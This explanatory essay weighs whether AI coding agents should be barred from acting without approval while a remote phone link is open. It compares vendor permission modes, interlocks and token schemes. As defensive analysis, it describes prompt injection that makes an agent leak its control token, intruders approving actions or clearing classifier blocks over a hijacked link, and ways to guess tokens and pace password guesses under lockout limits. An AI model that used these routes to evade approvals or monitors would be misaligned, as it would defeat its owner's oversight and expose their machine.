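# Linking an AI agent's autonomy to how exposed its control channel is

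## What autonomy levels and control channels are

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task on a computer. It reads files, runs commands or opens web pages, checks the result, and acts again. Anyone who runs an agent chooses its autonomy level and its control channel. The autonomy level is how much the agent may do before a person must agree. The control channel is any path by which someone can instruct the agent, answer its approval prompts, change its settings or stop it. Most people make these choices separately. People disagree about whether software should allow this, because an agent that acts without asking will act for anyone who reaches the channel.

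For example, a developer might leave a coding agent working overnight on a laptop to get a project's failing tests to pass. The developer goes to bed but can see what the agent is doing and send it messages from a phone.

### How a proposed action becomes a real one

A language model only produces text. Some of that text is a request to use a tool, such as running a command or changing a file, and ordinary software around the model determines whether the request goes ahead. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a task much like the developer's. The model requests a test run, and the software performs it and returns three failures. The model then requests the two relevant files. Next it requests an edit and a second test run, which passes. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool request, which here happens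 on the fourth turn. A larger task can take dozens of turns, and the loop has no limit unless the developer caps the turns or the spending.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can access the project's files and run any command the user could run in the terminal.

Suppose that at two in the morning the tests need a missing program, and the model requests a command that downloads an installation script from a website and runs it. Anthropic describes a fixed order of checks that Claude Code versions of late 2026 apply to such a request. Hooks, which are small scripts the owner has installed, run first and can refuse it. The owner's deny rules come next and block any request they match. Ask rules then send any request they match to a person. The permission mode, Claude Code's name for the autonomy level, takes effect only after these checks. In Manual mode, the software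 next checks the allow rules, which cover commands the owner has approved in advance, and if none matches, it stops and asks. If the request is refused, the model receives the refusal as the result and usually tries another approach or reports that it is stuck.

If an agent asks a question at two in the morning and nobody answers, it waits until someone replies in the morning. The developer can avoid this delay by telling the agent not to ask, or by having its questions sent to their phone.

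In approval-free mode, the script downloads and runs at once. Claude Code calls its version "bypass permissions", and it approves nearly all requests that reach the mode check. Hooks, deny rules and ask rules still apply, as does a check on a few catastrophic commands, such as one that deletes the entire home directory. According to Anthropic's documentation of 24 November 2026, the prompt for such a deletion has a two-minute countdown in the terminal; if nobody responds, the software refuses the deletion and the session continues. Anthropic recommends the mode only inside isolated environments such as containers, and warns that it gives no protection against prompt injection, in which an agent follows text it reads as if it were an instruction. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, but the figure does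 not separate sessions in containers from those on everyday laptops.

Under classifier review, a second model takes the place of the person. Claude Code does this in auto mode, which became the default on most subscription plans in August 2026. File reads and most edits inside the project skip the classifier, while shell commands and network requests mostly go to it, and it allows or blocks each one. It should stop the installation script, since downloading and executing code is on the default list of blocked actions. Two other entries on the list directly concern exposure and autonomy: opening a tunnel that exposes a local service to the public internet, and launching another agent that runs without approval or a sandbox. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person, if one is available. Anthropic says the mode "does not guarantee safety".

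Other products offer similar options. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents from two companies in May and June 2026. They found that the products tended toward two extremes, either frequent prompts or a reviewing model that users could barely inspect or adjust.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on request. At the next level, a collaborator shares the planning and tasks with the agent and can take over its part at any time. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and executes, but may be unable to take control directly. An approver is contacted only when the agent gets stuck, needs a password or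 is about to do something consequential. At the highest level, an observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while an agent that can use only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. They grant that capability can influence autonomy but deny that it determines it. Because autonomy is a setting, software can change it in response to other facts, for example by lowering it when a phone connects. As a step in this direction, they propose certificates in which an outside body would state the highest level at which a given agent may run in a given environment. The agent would need a new certificate if its environment changed.

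Real products fit the scale only roughly. Claude Code's Manual mode leaves planning to the agent, as the approver level does, but it asks before most changes, and Feng and colleagues list approval before actions as a control for the operator level. The mismatch matters more at the top level, where the observer cannot give the agent any input. The developer's overnight agent, in approval-free mode, acts about as freely as an observer's agent but still takes new instructions from the phone at any moment. The scale also defines the user as whoever issued the request, but doesn't address how that person connects or what happens if someone else connects in their place.

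### Who can reach the agent

Exposure depends on how many people and machines can reach the control channel, and on what they must prove first. The usual channels, ranked only by how many people and machines can reach them, are roughly as follows, from least to most exposed.

1. At the terminal, a person must sit at the laptop or already have an account on it.
2. A loopback port accepts connections only from programs on the same computer. (A port is a numbered address on which a program waits for connections.) Those programs include the web browser and anything else the developer has installed.
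3. A port on the local network is open to every device on the same Wi-Fi or office network.
4. A vendor relay passes messages through the vendor's servers, and the laptop accepts no incoming connections. Anyone on the internet can get as far as the vendor's login page, so the user's account is the gate.
5. In a shared chat, every member of the group may be able to write to the agent, and the gate is whatever governs membership.
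6. An open internet port will take a connection from anyone who finds the address. The only gate is the credential the owner has set, if there is one.

The developer's phone uses a vendor relay. In Claude Code's Remote Control feature, as Anthropic described it in November 2026, the laptop makes only outbound connections. It registers with Anthropic's servers and keeps polling them for work. The phone connects to the same servers, which route messages both ways. The developer can get a push notification when the agent needs a decision. This arrangement adds one more party to trust, since the conversation passes through the vendor's servers and is stored there while the link is active.

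How strictly each channel checks callers can reverse the order of the list. A port on home Wi-Fi with no password is easier to attack than a relay with strict sign-in, even though far fewer people can reach it. Anthropic offers an optional setting, still in beta in November 2026, that admits only enrolled devices whose user has signed in or confirmed their presence within the past 18 hours. Looser checks include bearer tokens, which are secret strings that give access to anyone who presents them, and session links, which are web addresses that open a running session behind a login or a token.

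A control channel's exposure also depends on where the server runs. The sample configuration in *Gateway operator scopes*, a documentation page for the agent-building toolkit PraisonAI, has the server listen on every network address the machine has. On a laptop behind a home router, this normally lets only devices on the local network connect, but the same setting on a rented server with a public address and no firewall lets anyone on the internet connect.

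### What a channel lets its holder do

The term "remote control" covers five powers: watching the agent, instructing it, approving its requests, changing its autonomy level and stopping it. A channel can provide some of these without the others.

Some software already separates different kinds of control over an agent to a degree. The Agent Client Protocol is a common format for messages between code editors and coding agents. *The Agent Client Protocol Overview* lists separate message types for the user's prompt, permission requests and switching the agent's mode. The code documentation in *agent-client-protocol 0.3.1* specifies that a client can switch modes at any time, even while the agent is generating a response, and that the mode can affect permissions. Any client allowed to send the mode-switching message can therefore change the agent's autonomy level. Under the protocol's specification,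 a cancel message makes the agent treat its pending permission requests as refused, but doesn't stop work it has listed as running in the background.

OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines behind a server called the Gateway, splits the powers by credential. As of late 2026, it has one scope for reading, another for approvals, and an administrative scope that covers all the others and is required to change the configuration. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* presents these as a guardrail among people who already trust one another and recommends separate Gateways for people who don't. PraisonAI has a comparable scheme, but if the owner sets no policy, it grants every authenticated client all the powers. Claude Code falls between these two. In September 2026, a connected phone could watch, instruct, approve and stop a session, and switch it among the more cautious modes, but according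 to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, users can't select auto mode or bypass permissions from the app.

What a stranger on the channel could do to the developer's laptop depends on how the channel's powers combine. With the power to watch, the stranger can read source code and perhaps some passwords. With the power to instruct, the stranger can ask for anything, but under per-action approval the developer still has to approve each action. If the channel also carries the power to approve, the stranger can answer the approval prompts instead. With the power to change the autonomy level, the stranger can remove the prompts altogether by switching the agent to approval-free mode. In that mode, the power to instruct is enough to run almost any command the developer could run.

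Classifier review is designed to guard against an agent that strays from its user's wishes, and it offers much less protection when the attacker is posing as the user. The classifier infers what the user wants from the user's messages, and Anthropic lets a user clear some blocks by naming the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. Messages from the phone join the same conversation as messages typed at the laptop, so an intruder who can instruct the agent can probably clear some of these blocks too. Certain other blocks, such as those on sending secrets to outside servers, are meant to hold whatever the user writes.

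Research on agent permissions has also focused mostly on agents that stray. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems. In nearly all of those with a named adversary, the adversary was an agent misled by prompt injection or its own errors. Only one of the 21 covered malicious users in a system shared by several people or agents.

### Two interlocks and the disputed case

An interlock is a mechanism that makes one dangerous condition impossible while another holds. For example, a microwave oven can't heat while its door is open. Two quite different interlocks are available for agents, and the two are often confused in arguments about "locking down" remote agents.

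An authentication interlock acts on the channel by making the agent refuse connections from other machines unless the developer has set a credential. Once the credential is set, the interlock imposes no further restrictions, so the developer can log in from the phone and run the agent in approval-free mode all night, as can anyone who steals the credential.

An autonomy interlock blocks or limits an agent's approval-free mode while its remote link is open, however strong the login is. When the developer connects by phone, the agent goes back to asking for approval. If the developer insists on approval-free mode, the remote link stays closed. Someone who steals the credential and connects therefore gets an agent that still stops for approval, which helps only if the thief can't give that approval.

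| | Local control only | Remote control |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval before each action** | The agent waits for someone at the keyboard | The prompt reaches the phone, and the answer returns over the same link |
| **No approval** | The agent acts at once for whoever is at the laptop | In dispute: the agent acts at once for whoever holds the link |

An agent in the bottom-left cell can still delete the wrong directory or obey a malicious web page, and neither interlock guards against these failures. Classifier review fits neither row, so anyone who writes an autonomy interlock has to decide whether an agent under such review counts as approval-free.

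There are four main positions on the disputed cell, where an agent acts without approval and takes remote instructions. The first would prohibit this combination. The second would require strong authentication on the channel and let anyone who authenticates choose the autonomy level. The third would isolate the agent in a container or virtual machine, where neither an intruder nor the agent's own mistakes could do much damage. The fourth would require a remote link for any unattended agent, because a developer who is away has no other way to see what the agent is doing and stop it.

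## The case for barring unattended agents from remote control

Two checks normally protect a laptop that runs an agent. The developer approves each action, and the gate on the control channel limits who can give the agent orders. Each check can cover for a failure in the other. The developer can refuse a stranger's command at the approval prompt, and a closed channel keeps strangers from instructing an agent that acts without approval. An agent that acts without approval on an exposed channel has neither protection, and the developer may not notice an intrusion until after the damage is done.

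The risks from exposing an agent's control channel and from letting the agent act without approval multiply. If p is the chance that an outsider takes over the channel in a given year, and q is the chance that the outsider's commands then run, the yearly chance of a successful attack is p × q. In a made-up example, opening the channel to the internet raises p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and dropping approval raises q from 1 in 10 to nearly 1. Opening the channel alone makes an attack 100 times as likely, and dropping approval alone makes it about 10 times as likely. Doing both makes it about 1,000 times as likely, and this is the only case that a bar on the combination rules out.

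How much the bar helps depends on who can answer the approval prompts. In Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI, a connected phone can approve actions as well as request them, so q stays near 1 for an intruder with the phone's login, even when the agent asks for approval. Copilot CLI accepts answers from the terminal and the phone at the same time and, according to GitHub, acts on the first one it receives, so an intruder can approve an action while the owner is asleep. The bar helps much more against people who can instruct the agent but can't approve its actions, such as members of a group chat with limited rights. To stop an account thief as well, a vendor would have to require approval at the keyboard or on a second device with its own credential, instead of over the remote link.

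### Meta's Rule of Two

The nearest general principle is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which borrows its name from a security policy of the Chromium browser project. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
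- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. At a minimum it needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. A spam message contains instructions for the assistant to collect the user's private mail and forward it to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant has all three properties, so removing any one prevents it. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send mail only to known recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

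The developer's overnight agent has [B] and [C] because its job requires them. Whether it has [A] depends on what it reads. Meta discusses hostile text in data, such as emails and web pages, but doesn't discuss who can reach the control channel. Its reasoning extends naturally to that channel. A message that arrives through an open port with no password is clearly an untrustworthy input, so it gives the agent [A] as well. The agent then needs supervision, which an autonomy interlock would impose.

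The rule gives much less support for barring unattended agents from remote control when the control channel is behind a strong login, because the messages then presumably come from the owner. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can access and change production systems. Meta would let it run with few human interventions and protect it by filtering everything it reads according to who wrote it. This is close to the position that vendors should secure the channel and leave the autonomy level to the user.

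In another respect, the rule is stricter than the bar. An agent that fetches web pages overnight has [A] even with the remote link closed, so Meta would still require supervision, but the bar would not apply.

Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration partway through a session. It might start with web access and no sensitive data, then make a one-way switch that cuts off outside communication before it accesses internal systems. An interlock that tightens when a phone connects would apply the same idea to the control channel. Meta concedes that the rule fits some jobs badly, such as background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. An overnight coding run is one example. For these jobs, Meta says it will look into using oversight agents as supervisors, which would allow something like Claude Code's classifier, provided it is reliable enough.

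### Four ways to build the interlock

A vendor persuaded by the argument can build an autonomy interlock in at least four ways, and they stop different things.

The bluntest way to enforce the bar is for the software to refuse to open a remote link for an agent in approval-free mode, and to refuse to start approval-free mode while a link is open. This prevents anyone from ending up with the combination by accident or through a forgotten script. The software has to repeat the check at every connection and every change of mode, because otherwise a developer could launch in a cautious mode, connect a phone, and then switch to approval-free mode.

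A remote cap limits which modes the phone can select, so an intruder can't turn off approval prompts and then order the agent to do whatever they like. It doesn't affect an approval-free mode that the developer set at the keyboard before going to bed.

Reducing the agent's autonomy on connection covers that case, since the agent goes back to asking for approval as soon as a remote device connects, whatever the local setting was. But this would interrupt overnight jobs. A developer who wakes at three and checks on the agent by phone would halt it at its next significant action, and after a few such nights would stop checking. A gentler version would let the developer watch from the phone without changing the agent's mode, and tighten the mode only when the developer sends an instruction from it.

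Under one-way control, a remote device such as a phone can lower the agent's autonomy but never raise it. An intruder who changes the mode setting can therefore only slow the job down. But a session that already runs without approvals will continue to do so until someone lowers its autonomy, and a developer who lowers it remotely has to go to the laptop to raise it again. One-way control is stricter than a cap in one respect, because a cap lets the phone raise autonomy from the strictest mode to the highest one permitted.

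### Claude Code caps the phone and hides the keyboard setting

Claude Code uses a remote cap, which keeps Auto and Bypass off the phone's menu. In September 2026 the menu offered Manual, Accept edits and Plan, so whoever holds the phone can still raise autonomy somewhat by switching the session from Manual to Accept edits. Claude Code will then edit files, and run commands that move or delete files inside the project folder, without asking. The person with the phone can also take a session out of Auto, but only someone at the laptop can put it back.

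Starting with version 2.1.283, Anthropic extends the Auto default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. A developer who accepts the defaults, connects the phone and goes to bed therefore leaves the agent in Auto mode, with a classifier reviewing its actions. The developer could not have selected that mode from the phone.

Bypass stays on during remote control if it was set at the keyboard. According to Anthropic, the session never reports Bypass to the servers that feed the phone, so switching to it at the terminal doesn't change the phone's display. The phone may show Manual while the agent acts without asking. Anthropic allows this combination but hides it from the phone. This does little to hinder an intruder, because the first command that runs without a prompt reveals the setting. It is a bigger problem for a developer who has forgotten last night's setting, because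 someone who sees "Manual" on the phone has no reason to select it.

Plan mode is a weak safeguard in an interactive terminal session launched with Bypass available. It normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. In these sessions, Claude Code still instructs the model to plan without editing, but any edit or command the model attempts runs without a prompt. The approval prompt for a finished plan also includes an option that switches to Bypass for the rest of the session, so limiting the modes on the phone's menu works only if the phone can't choose that option either.

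Anthropic is stricter about sessions that begin remotely. In server mode, the developer runs a command on the laptop, which then waits for remote connections and creates sessions for them. In *Claude Code Remote Control*, the software developer Willison (2026) describes trying this the day after its release in February 2026, with the flag that normally skips permission prompts. Claude Code ignored the flag without showing an error, so Willison had to approve every new action.

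By November the software handled unsuitable flags more openly. According to Anthropic, if a developer puts a general Claude Code flag before the remote-control command, the server silently drops it only when doing so can't change what the sessions can do. Otherwise, it refuses to start and names the flag to remove. It would presumably refuse a flag that turns off approvals. An open refusal is better for the developer than the silent one in Willison's case, because someone could go to sleep thinking the agent will work without asking for approval when it is actually waiting at its first prompt. The server does have its own permission mode setting at launch, which Anthropic's September example sets to Accept edits.

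Several other limits on Bypass apply wherever the user is. A session can't enter it unless the user enabled it at launch. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in Bypass as root, the account with unlimited power over the machine, unless it detects a recognized sandbox. It also ignores a request for Bypass in a project's own settings file. That file comes with the code, so a malicious repository could otherwise remove the approval prompts for everyone who opened it.

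Anthropic applies the same caution to the remote connection. A project's settings file can stop Remote Control from connecting automatically, but it can't make it connect. This applies one-way control to exposure, and restricts the repository's author instead of the phone. A stranger's repository therefore can't use its settings to switch on either unattended operation or Remote Control, which are dangerous in combination, though the laptop's owner can switch on both.

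An organization that wants to bar the combination of Bypass and Remote Control has to disable one of them entirely. Administrators can disable either, but each setting applies all the time, regardless of the other. Customers using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, have a limited form of this bar, because Remote Control is unavailable to them while Bypass remains available.

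### Codex and Copilot CLI

OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) announced a preview of Codex on the phone on 14 May 2026 and reported that Codex had more than 4 million weekly users. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Remote connections* describes a design that places no extra cap on the agent's permissions when it is controlled from a phone. The phone works with the permissions of the computer it connects to, and that computer's sandbox and approval rules still apply. If the owner has chosen full access in the desktop app, the phone gets an agent with full access.

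According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs by default in a sandbox that limits its writing to the project folder and blocks network access for its commands, and it asks for approval before going beyond those limits. A command-line flag nicknamed "yolo" removes both the sandbox and the approvals, and OpenAI labels it "not recommended".

OpenAI has built a true interlock elsewhere in the same product. Codex can route its commands' network traffic through a proxy, a program that controls which destinations they can reach. One risky setting lets other machines connect to the proxy. Another lets commands use Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. If the owner turns on both, Codex overrides the first and keeps the proxy on loopback, so that other machines can't reach the computer's internal services through it. This interlock doesn't cover the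 control channel, but it works the way supporters of the bar want, by refusing a dangerous combination of settings that are each tolerable alone.

Copilot CLI controls the agent's autonomy separately from its permissions. GitHub's *Remote control CLI sessions on web and mobile in public preview* (April 2026) lists autopilot among the modes a remote user can select, alongside plan and interactive. Autopilot lets the agent continue through a task on its own, but doesn't automatically answer its permission requests. GitHub's September documentation lists /allow-all, the command that grants every permission at once, as unavailable from the remote interface. An intruder can therefore switch the agent to autopilot, but has to approve its permission requests one at a time.

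GitHub's *Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available* (May 2026) adds that the user's settings determine which requests can be approved or denied from the phone. An owner who types /allow-all at the terminal and then leaves would have few requests to answer by phone. GitHub does bar remote control of runs that a script starts with a single prompt, which excludes one common type of unattended agent. Companies can also disable remote control on particular devices, such as machines that hold production credentials.

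| | Claude Code (September–November 2026) | Codex (May 2026) | Copilot CLI (April–September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the phone approve actions?** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Modes the phone can select** | Manual, Accept edits, Plan | None listed; the owner sets the level on the desktop | Plan, interactive, autopilot |
| **Approval-free setting made at the computer** | Stays in force, and the phone doesn't show it | Applies to the phone's session too | The terminal's settings carry over, but the phone can't use /allow-all |

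None of the three enforces a full bar. None has strict one-way control either, partly because of how approvals work. OpenAI notes that in Codex, an approval given on the phone may apply once or last longer, depending on the request and the computer's configuration. A lasting approval raises the agent's autonomy as a change of mode does, but for a narrower set of actions. To prevent the phone from raising the agent's autonomy, a vendor would have to make every remote approval expire after one use.

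### Official advice and proposals to tie autonomy to evidence

Much of the official work in 2026 was still about defining the problem. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) reports that a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names dynamic agent identity and authorization as an emerging standards problem. NIST and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also have an AI Agent Standards Initiative. More concrete advice comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. According to Shajari, its 2026 list for agents recommends authorizing each action, keeping privileges short-lived, and adjusting autonomy and human oversight as conditions change. Barring unattended agents from remote control would be one strict way to follow the last recommendation.

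OpenAI tells Codex users not to expose the server behind the app directly on a shared or public network. It tells those who need to reach the server from outside to use a VPN, which provides a private encrypted connection.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for security managers, defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential thing it can bring about before somebody or something else must make an independent decision. For an agent that runs without approvals on an everyday laptop, that is nearly anything the user's account can do. The guide recommends stronger controls as potential impact grows, and it warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder may take. Both points favor barring such agents from remote control over letting anyone with a valid login choose the autonomy level. But the bar has a weakness,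 because an approval from the same phone that gave the order isn't an independent decision.

Shajari proposes a general mechanism for changing an agent's authority while it runs. The owner declares a ceiling, the most the agent may ever do. Below the ceiling, the agent's effective authority depends on evidence that it can safely be trusted with that much. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if it passes two tests:

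Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X)

Here X is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A test result can stop applying when conditions change, even if nobody has found a fault in it. The system works out which safety claims the remaining evidence supports, and a policy turns those claims into permissions that never exceed the ceiling. Shajari's example is a trading agent that has passed its tests in calm markets. When markets are severely disrupted, that evidence no longer applies, even though the agent hasn't changed, so the system might cut its position limits, require human approval, or restrict it to recommendations. The agent can regain its authority later.

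This scheme applies easily to the developer's laptop, though Shajari doesn't discuss this kind of remote control. If approval-free mode is justified partly because only the developer can give orders, that evidence no longer applies when a remote link opens, so the agent goes back to asking for approval. It regains its earlier authority when the link closes.

Shajari also addresses actions that were approved before the agent's autonomy was lowered but haven't happened yet. In the trading example, the system approves an order under version 41 of the agent's authority and queues it. New evidence then reduces the trading limit and creates version 42. A gate next to the broker compares the version numbers and rejects the order. Similarly, Claude Code or Codex may queue a command on the laptop just before the phone connects. Unless something checks that command again when it runs, it will run under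 the old rules.

The same paper shows why "lower but never raise" is harder to define than it sounds. Shajari counts one level of authority as lower than another only if it is no more permissive in any respect, and many pairs of levels can't be ranked that way. Auto and Accept edits in Claude Code appear to be such a pair. As Anthropic describes them, Auto sends a shell command that deletes project files to the classifier, which blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Accept edits runs the same command without asking, although it prompts for most other shell commands, many of which Auto would let through. Switching the session from Auto to Accept edits by phone therefore looks like a reduction in the agent's authority, but it gives the agent more freedom to delete files inside the project.

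The evidence for Shajari's scheme is narrow. The prototype covers only trading, with a simulated broker. The tests check that authority shrinks and recovers as designed, and that the system rejects outdated orders. They show that software can tie authority to changing conditions, but they don't measure whether doing so prevents harm.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler procedure in use at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate an agent's capability on a five-step scale, which sets the highest autonomy level they may consider. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable and, if not, move down. If even the lowest level is too risky, the agent needs a redesign. One of the company's agents can find and repair gaps in drilling data by itself, but it runs one level below its maximum, with a person approving consequential actions,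 because a bad repair could corrupt other systems. Another can analyze oil-field reports but may only advise, because a mistake with underground equipment is hard to undo.

Zheng and colleagues weigh impact, reversibility, accountability and safeguards. The exposure of the control channel isn't one of their factors, but it could easily be added. They already allow an organization to lower an agent's level when operating conditions change, without rating its capability again, and opening a remote link is such a change. Their two deployments show that a large company can deliberately run agents below their capability, but neither tested whether remote access should lower the level.

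### Would a bar push people to something worse?

The most practical objection is that people who want an unattended agent on their phone will get one anyway. HAPI, a third-party tool, lets users approve an agent's actions through Telegram and also has a "yolo" mode. It provides no sandbox, and the agent has all the user's permissions. Its documentation includes the warning "Treat yolo mode like giving someone your terminal." The suggested safeguards, which are a separate machine, a container or a restricted account, are left to the user. Willison noted in February that control from a phone was one of OpenClaw's main selling points.

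An even simpler workaround is SSH, the standard tool for opening a terminal on a distant computer. A developer can log in to the laptop from elsewhere and start Claude Code there with Bypass on. The software treats this as a local session, so an interlock that checks only for the vendor's own remote feature never engages. SSH isn't necessarily less secure than that feature, since a server that accepts only trusted keys is well protected. Hastily opened ports and third-party tools are the greater danger.

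Unreliable permission prompts also tempt users to give an agent full access. TechFinitive's *How to remote control ChatGPT Codex from your phone* found that Codex's permission requests sometimes failed to appear in the mobile app, so a job stalled until someone approved it at the desktop. Full access prevents these stalls. TechFinitive advises against using it on a machine people rely on, but a user with a deadline may do so anyway.

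The objection holds only if enough users respond to a bar by improvising their own access. Let s be the share of would-be users who do so, and suppose the rest accept prompts and face little risk. The bar then reduces total harm only if s is smaller than the risk of the official unattended link divided by the risk of the improvised one. If improvised access is ten times as dangerous, the bar increases total harm once more than one user in ten improvises. HAPI shows that some demand exists, but it gives no estimate of s.

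Vendors could reduce s by making prompts reach the phone reliably and by using classifier review, which removes most of the interruptions that drive people to approval-free mode. s also depends on the choice of interlock. A refusal to start or a drop on connection gives users a reason to leave because it takes away something they had. A cap or one-way control takes away very little, since the owner can still set any mode at the keyboard, but that also leaves the dangerous combination available.

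Whether a ban helps also depends on the channel. If the official link is an open port with a weak password or none, it is already about as dangerous as anything a user could improvise, so a ban helps even if many people evade it. But a vendor relay with strict sign-in and device checks may be so much safer than the alternatives that a ban would do net harm even if only a few people evaded it.

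## The case for securing the channel and leaving autonomy to the user

People who favor securing the channel think owners are entitled to run unattended agents. A developer who turns off approvals at the keyboard has already accepted the risk of the agent's mistakes, and connecting a phone doesn't make those mistakes worse. The remote link only adds a way for someone else to gain access. On this view, the vendor's job is to make sure that whoever connects is the owner, and then to let the owner choose any autonomy level.

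The made-up figures used earlier favor this position. In them, an open channel with approvals has a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. If the developer drops the approvals but authenticates so well that takeovers fall back to 1 in 10,000, the risk is also about 1 in 10,000, ten times lower. Whether real authentication cuts takeovers that much depends on how credentials get lost.

The usual precedent is remote login to a server. Administrators have used SSH for decades to control machines far more valuable than a laptop. Once the server has checked their key, it opens a shell where they can delete every file they own without a prompt. Nobody expects the server to require confirmation for each command just because the administrator is in another city. Some agents already use SSH too. Anthropic documents a beta feature in which Claude Desktop connects to a remote machine through the user's SSH client,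 then installs and runs Claude Code there.

The precedent is more mixed than it looks, because many servers require stronger proof of identity before granting more power. Since 2015, the most common SSH server has by default refused passwords for remote logins to the all-powerful root account, but accepted keys. Many servers also make administrators who have already logged in retype a password before running a command with root's powers.

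### How a session link works

Many agents with a web interface authenticate their owner through a link that contains a bearer token. One is Kimi Code, a coding agent from Moonshot AI. The command described in the company's *Using Kimi Code in the browser* starts a web server on the user's laptop and prints a link that ends in "#token=" and a long secret. Anyone who opens the full link can chat with the agent, answer its approval prompts and review its changes.

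Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the coding agent Qwen Code, recommends generating the token with a command that reads 32 random bytes from the operating system and writes them as 64 hexadecimal digits.

A token is safer after the "#" in a link than after a "?". When a browser requests a page, it sends the part after the "?" but not the part after the "#", called the fragment, which it uses locally. Browsers also leave out the fragment when they tell one site which page a visitor came from. A token in the fragment therefore stays out of the access logs of the server and any proxy along the way. People copy such logs into bug reports, and many more people can read them than should control an agent. *Remote Access*, a guide to a proxy for coding agents, shows the riskier form, with the token after a "?".

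Once the page has loaded, its script reads the token from the URL fragment and attaches it to each later request in the Authorization header. A browser can't attach that header when somebody opens an address, so the server has to send the page to anyone who requests it. *Security Considerations*, from the documentation of ToolRegistry, a library that manages agents' tools, describes this exception. The page contains no private data, and it prompts for the token at the first request that needs one.

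The server then compares the token it receives with the one it holds. A naive comparison stops at the first wrong character, so a guess that starts correctly takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who could measure that delay could find the token one digit at a time, in at most 16 × 64 = 1,024 guesses plus repeats to average out the noise. Qwen Code prevents this by hashing both strings to the same length and comparing them in constant time. It also gives the same refusal whether the token is missing, malformed or wrong.

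Simple tokens of this kind often stay valid until somebody replaces them. In Kimi Code, the owner runs a command that generates a new token, and every running server switches to it at once. Qwen Code version 0.17.0 gives all clients the same token, so an owner who wants to cut off a lost phone has to cut off every other device too. JetBrains, which makes code editors, puts a one-time token and a fingerprint in its remote connection links, and the client uses the fingerprint to check that it has reached the right machine. Nobody else can connect with the link once the owner has used it, but someone who gets hold of it earlier can connect first.

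The fragment protects the token only from servers' logs. The full link can still end up in the browser's history, a screenshot, or a chat message the developer sends to their own phone. Cloudex, a small tool for controlling an agent from a phone, embeds the token in a QR code and warns users not to share it. ToolRegistry's page saves the token in the browser's local storage, where any script that runs on the page can read it. The token can also leak over the network. Kimi Code's links for other devices on the same Wi-Fi use unencrypted HTTP, so the page sends the token in readable form with every request after the first.

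The agent can also leak the token, because it can usually read whatever its owner's account can read. PraisonAI saves an automatically generated token in a file that only the owner's account can open, which keeps out other users but not an agent running under that account. Qwen Code deletes the token from the settings it passes to the agent process, but if the developer has also written the token into a shell start-up file, the agent can read it there. A malicious web page could use prompt injection to make the agent send the token to an attacker, who could then log in directly.

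### Guessing a token and guessing a password

A token of 32 random bytes has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. An attacker making a trillion guesses a second would need about 2 × 10⁵⁷ years on average to find the right one. ToolRegistry generates tokens of 32 hexadecimal digits, which is only 16 bytes. Guessing one at the same speed would still take about 5 × 10¹⁸ years, hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe, so making tokens longer than 16 bytes has no practical value.

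Passwords are much weaker. Eight random lower-case letters give 26⁸ possibilities, about 209 billion. If a server answers 10,000 guesses a second and never blocks anyone, an attacker finds the password in four months on average. But few people choose their letters at random, and if the password is among the million most common, the same attacker finds it in under two minutes.

Limits on failed logins help a good deal, but less than they appear to. The sample settings in OpenClaw's *Configuration* block an address for five minutes after ten failures within a minute. An attacker who stops at nine guesses a minute should never trigger the block, and can try a million common passwords in 77 days. The software counts failures separately for each address, so an attacker with a thousand hijacked computers could try them all in under two hours.

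For these reasons, software that generates the secret is safer than software that asks the owner to choose one. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* describes checks on secrets that owners supply. The server won't start if the token is blank, a placeholder copied from the published examples, or the word "undefined" or "null", which a faulty script can insert when a value is missing. A separate audit command warns about secrets shorter than 24 characters. But software can't easily tell a random string from a long, predictable one, and 24 identical letters would presumably pass the length check.

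### Start-up rules in Qwen Code, Kimi Code and OpenClaw

Qwen announced its experimental server in May 2026 as a way to control Qwen Code from web pages, editor plugins and chat bots. In version 0.17.0, the server listens on loopback by default and requires no token. If the owner configures it to listen on other addresses without setting a token, it will not start. This simple authentication interlock lets the owner discover the missing token before anyone can connect.

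Some requests need a token even on loopback, including those that write files directly, switch tools on or off, or change the approval mode. Someone who holds the token can therefore change how much the agent may do without asking. (Another passage in the same document, apparently left over from an earlier version, describes the approval mode as fixed when the server starts.) According to *Approval Mode*, a page of Qwen Code's documentation, the highest setting, YOLO, approves file edits and shell commands automatically.

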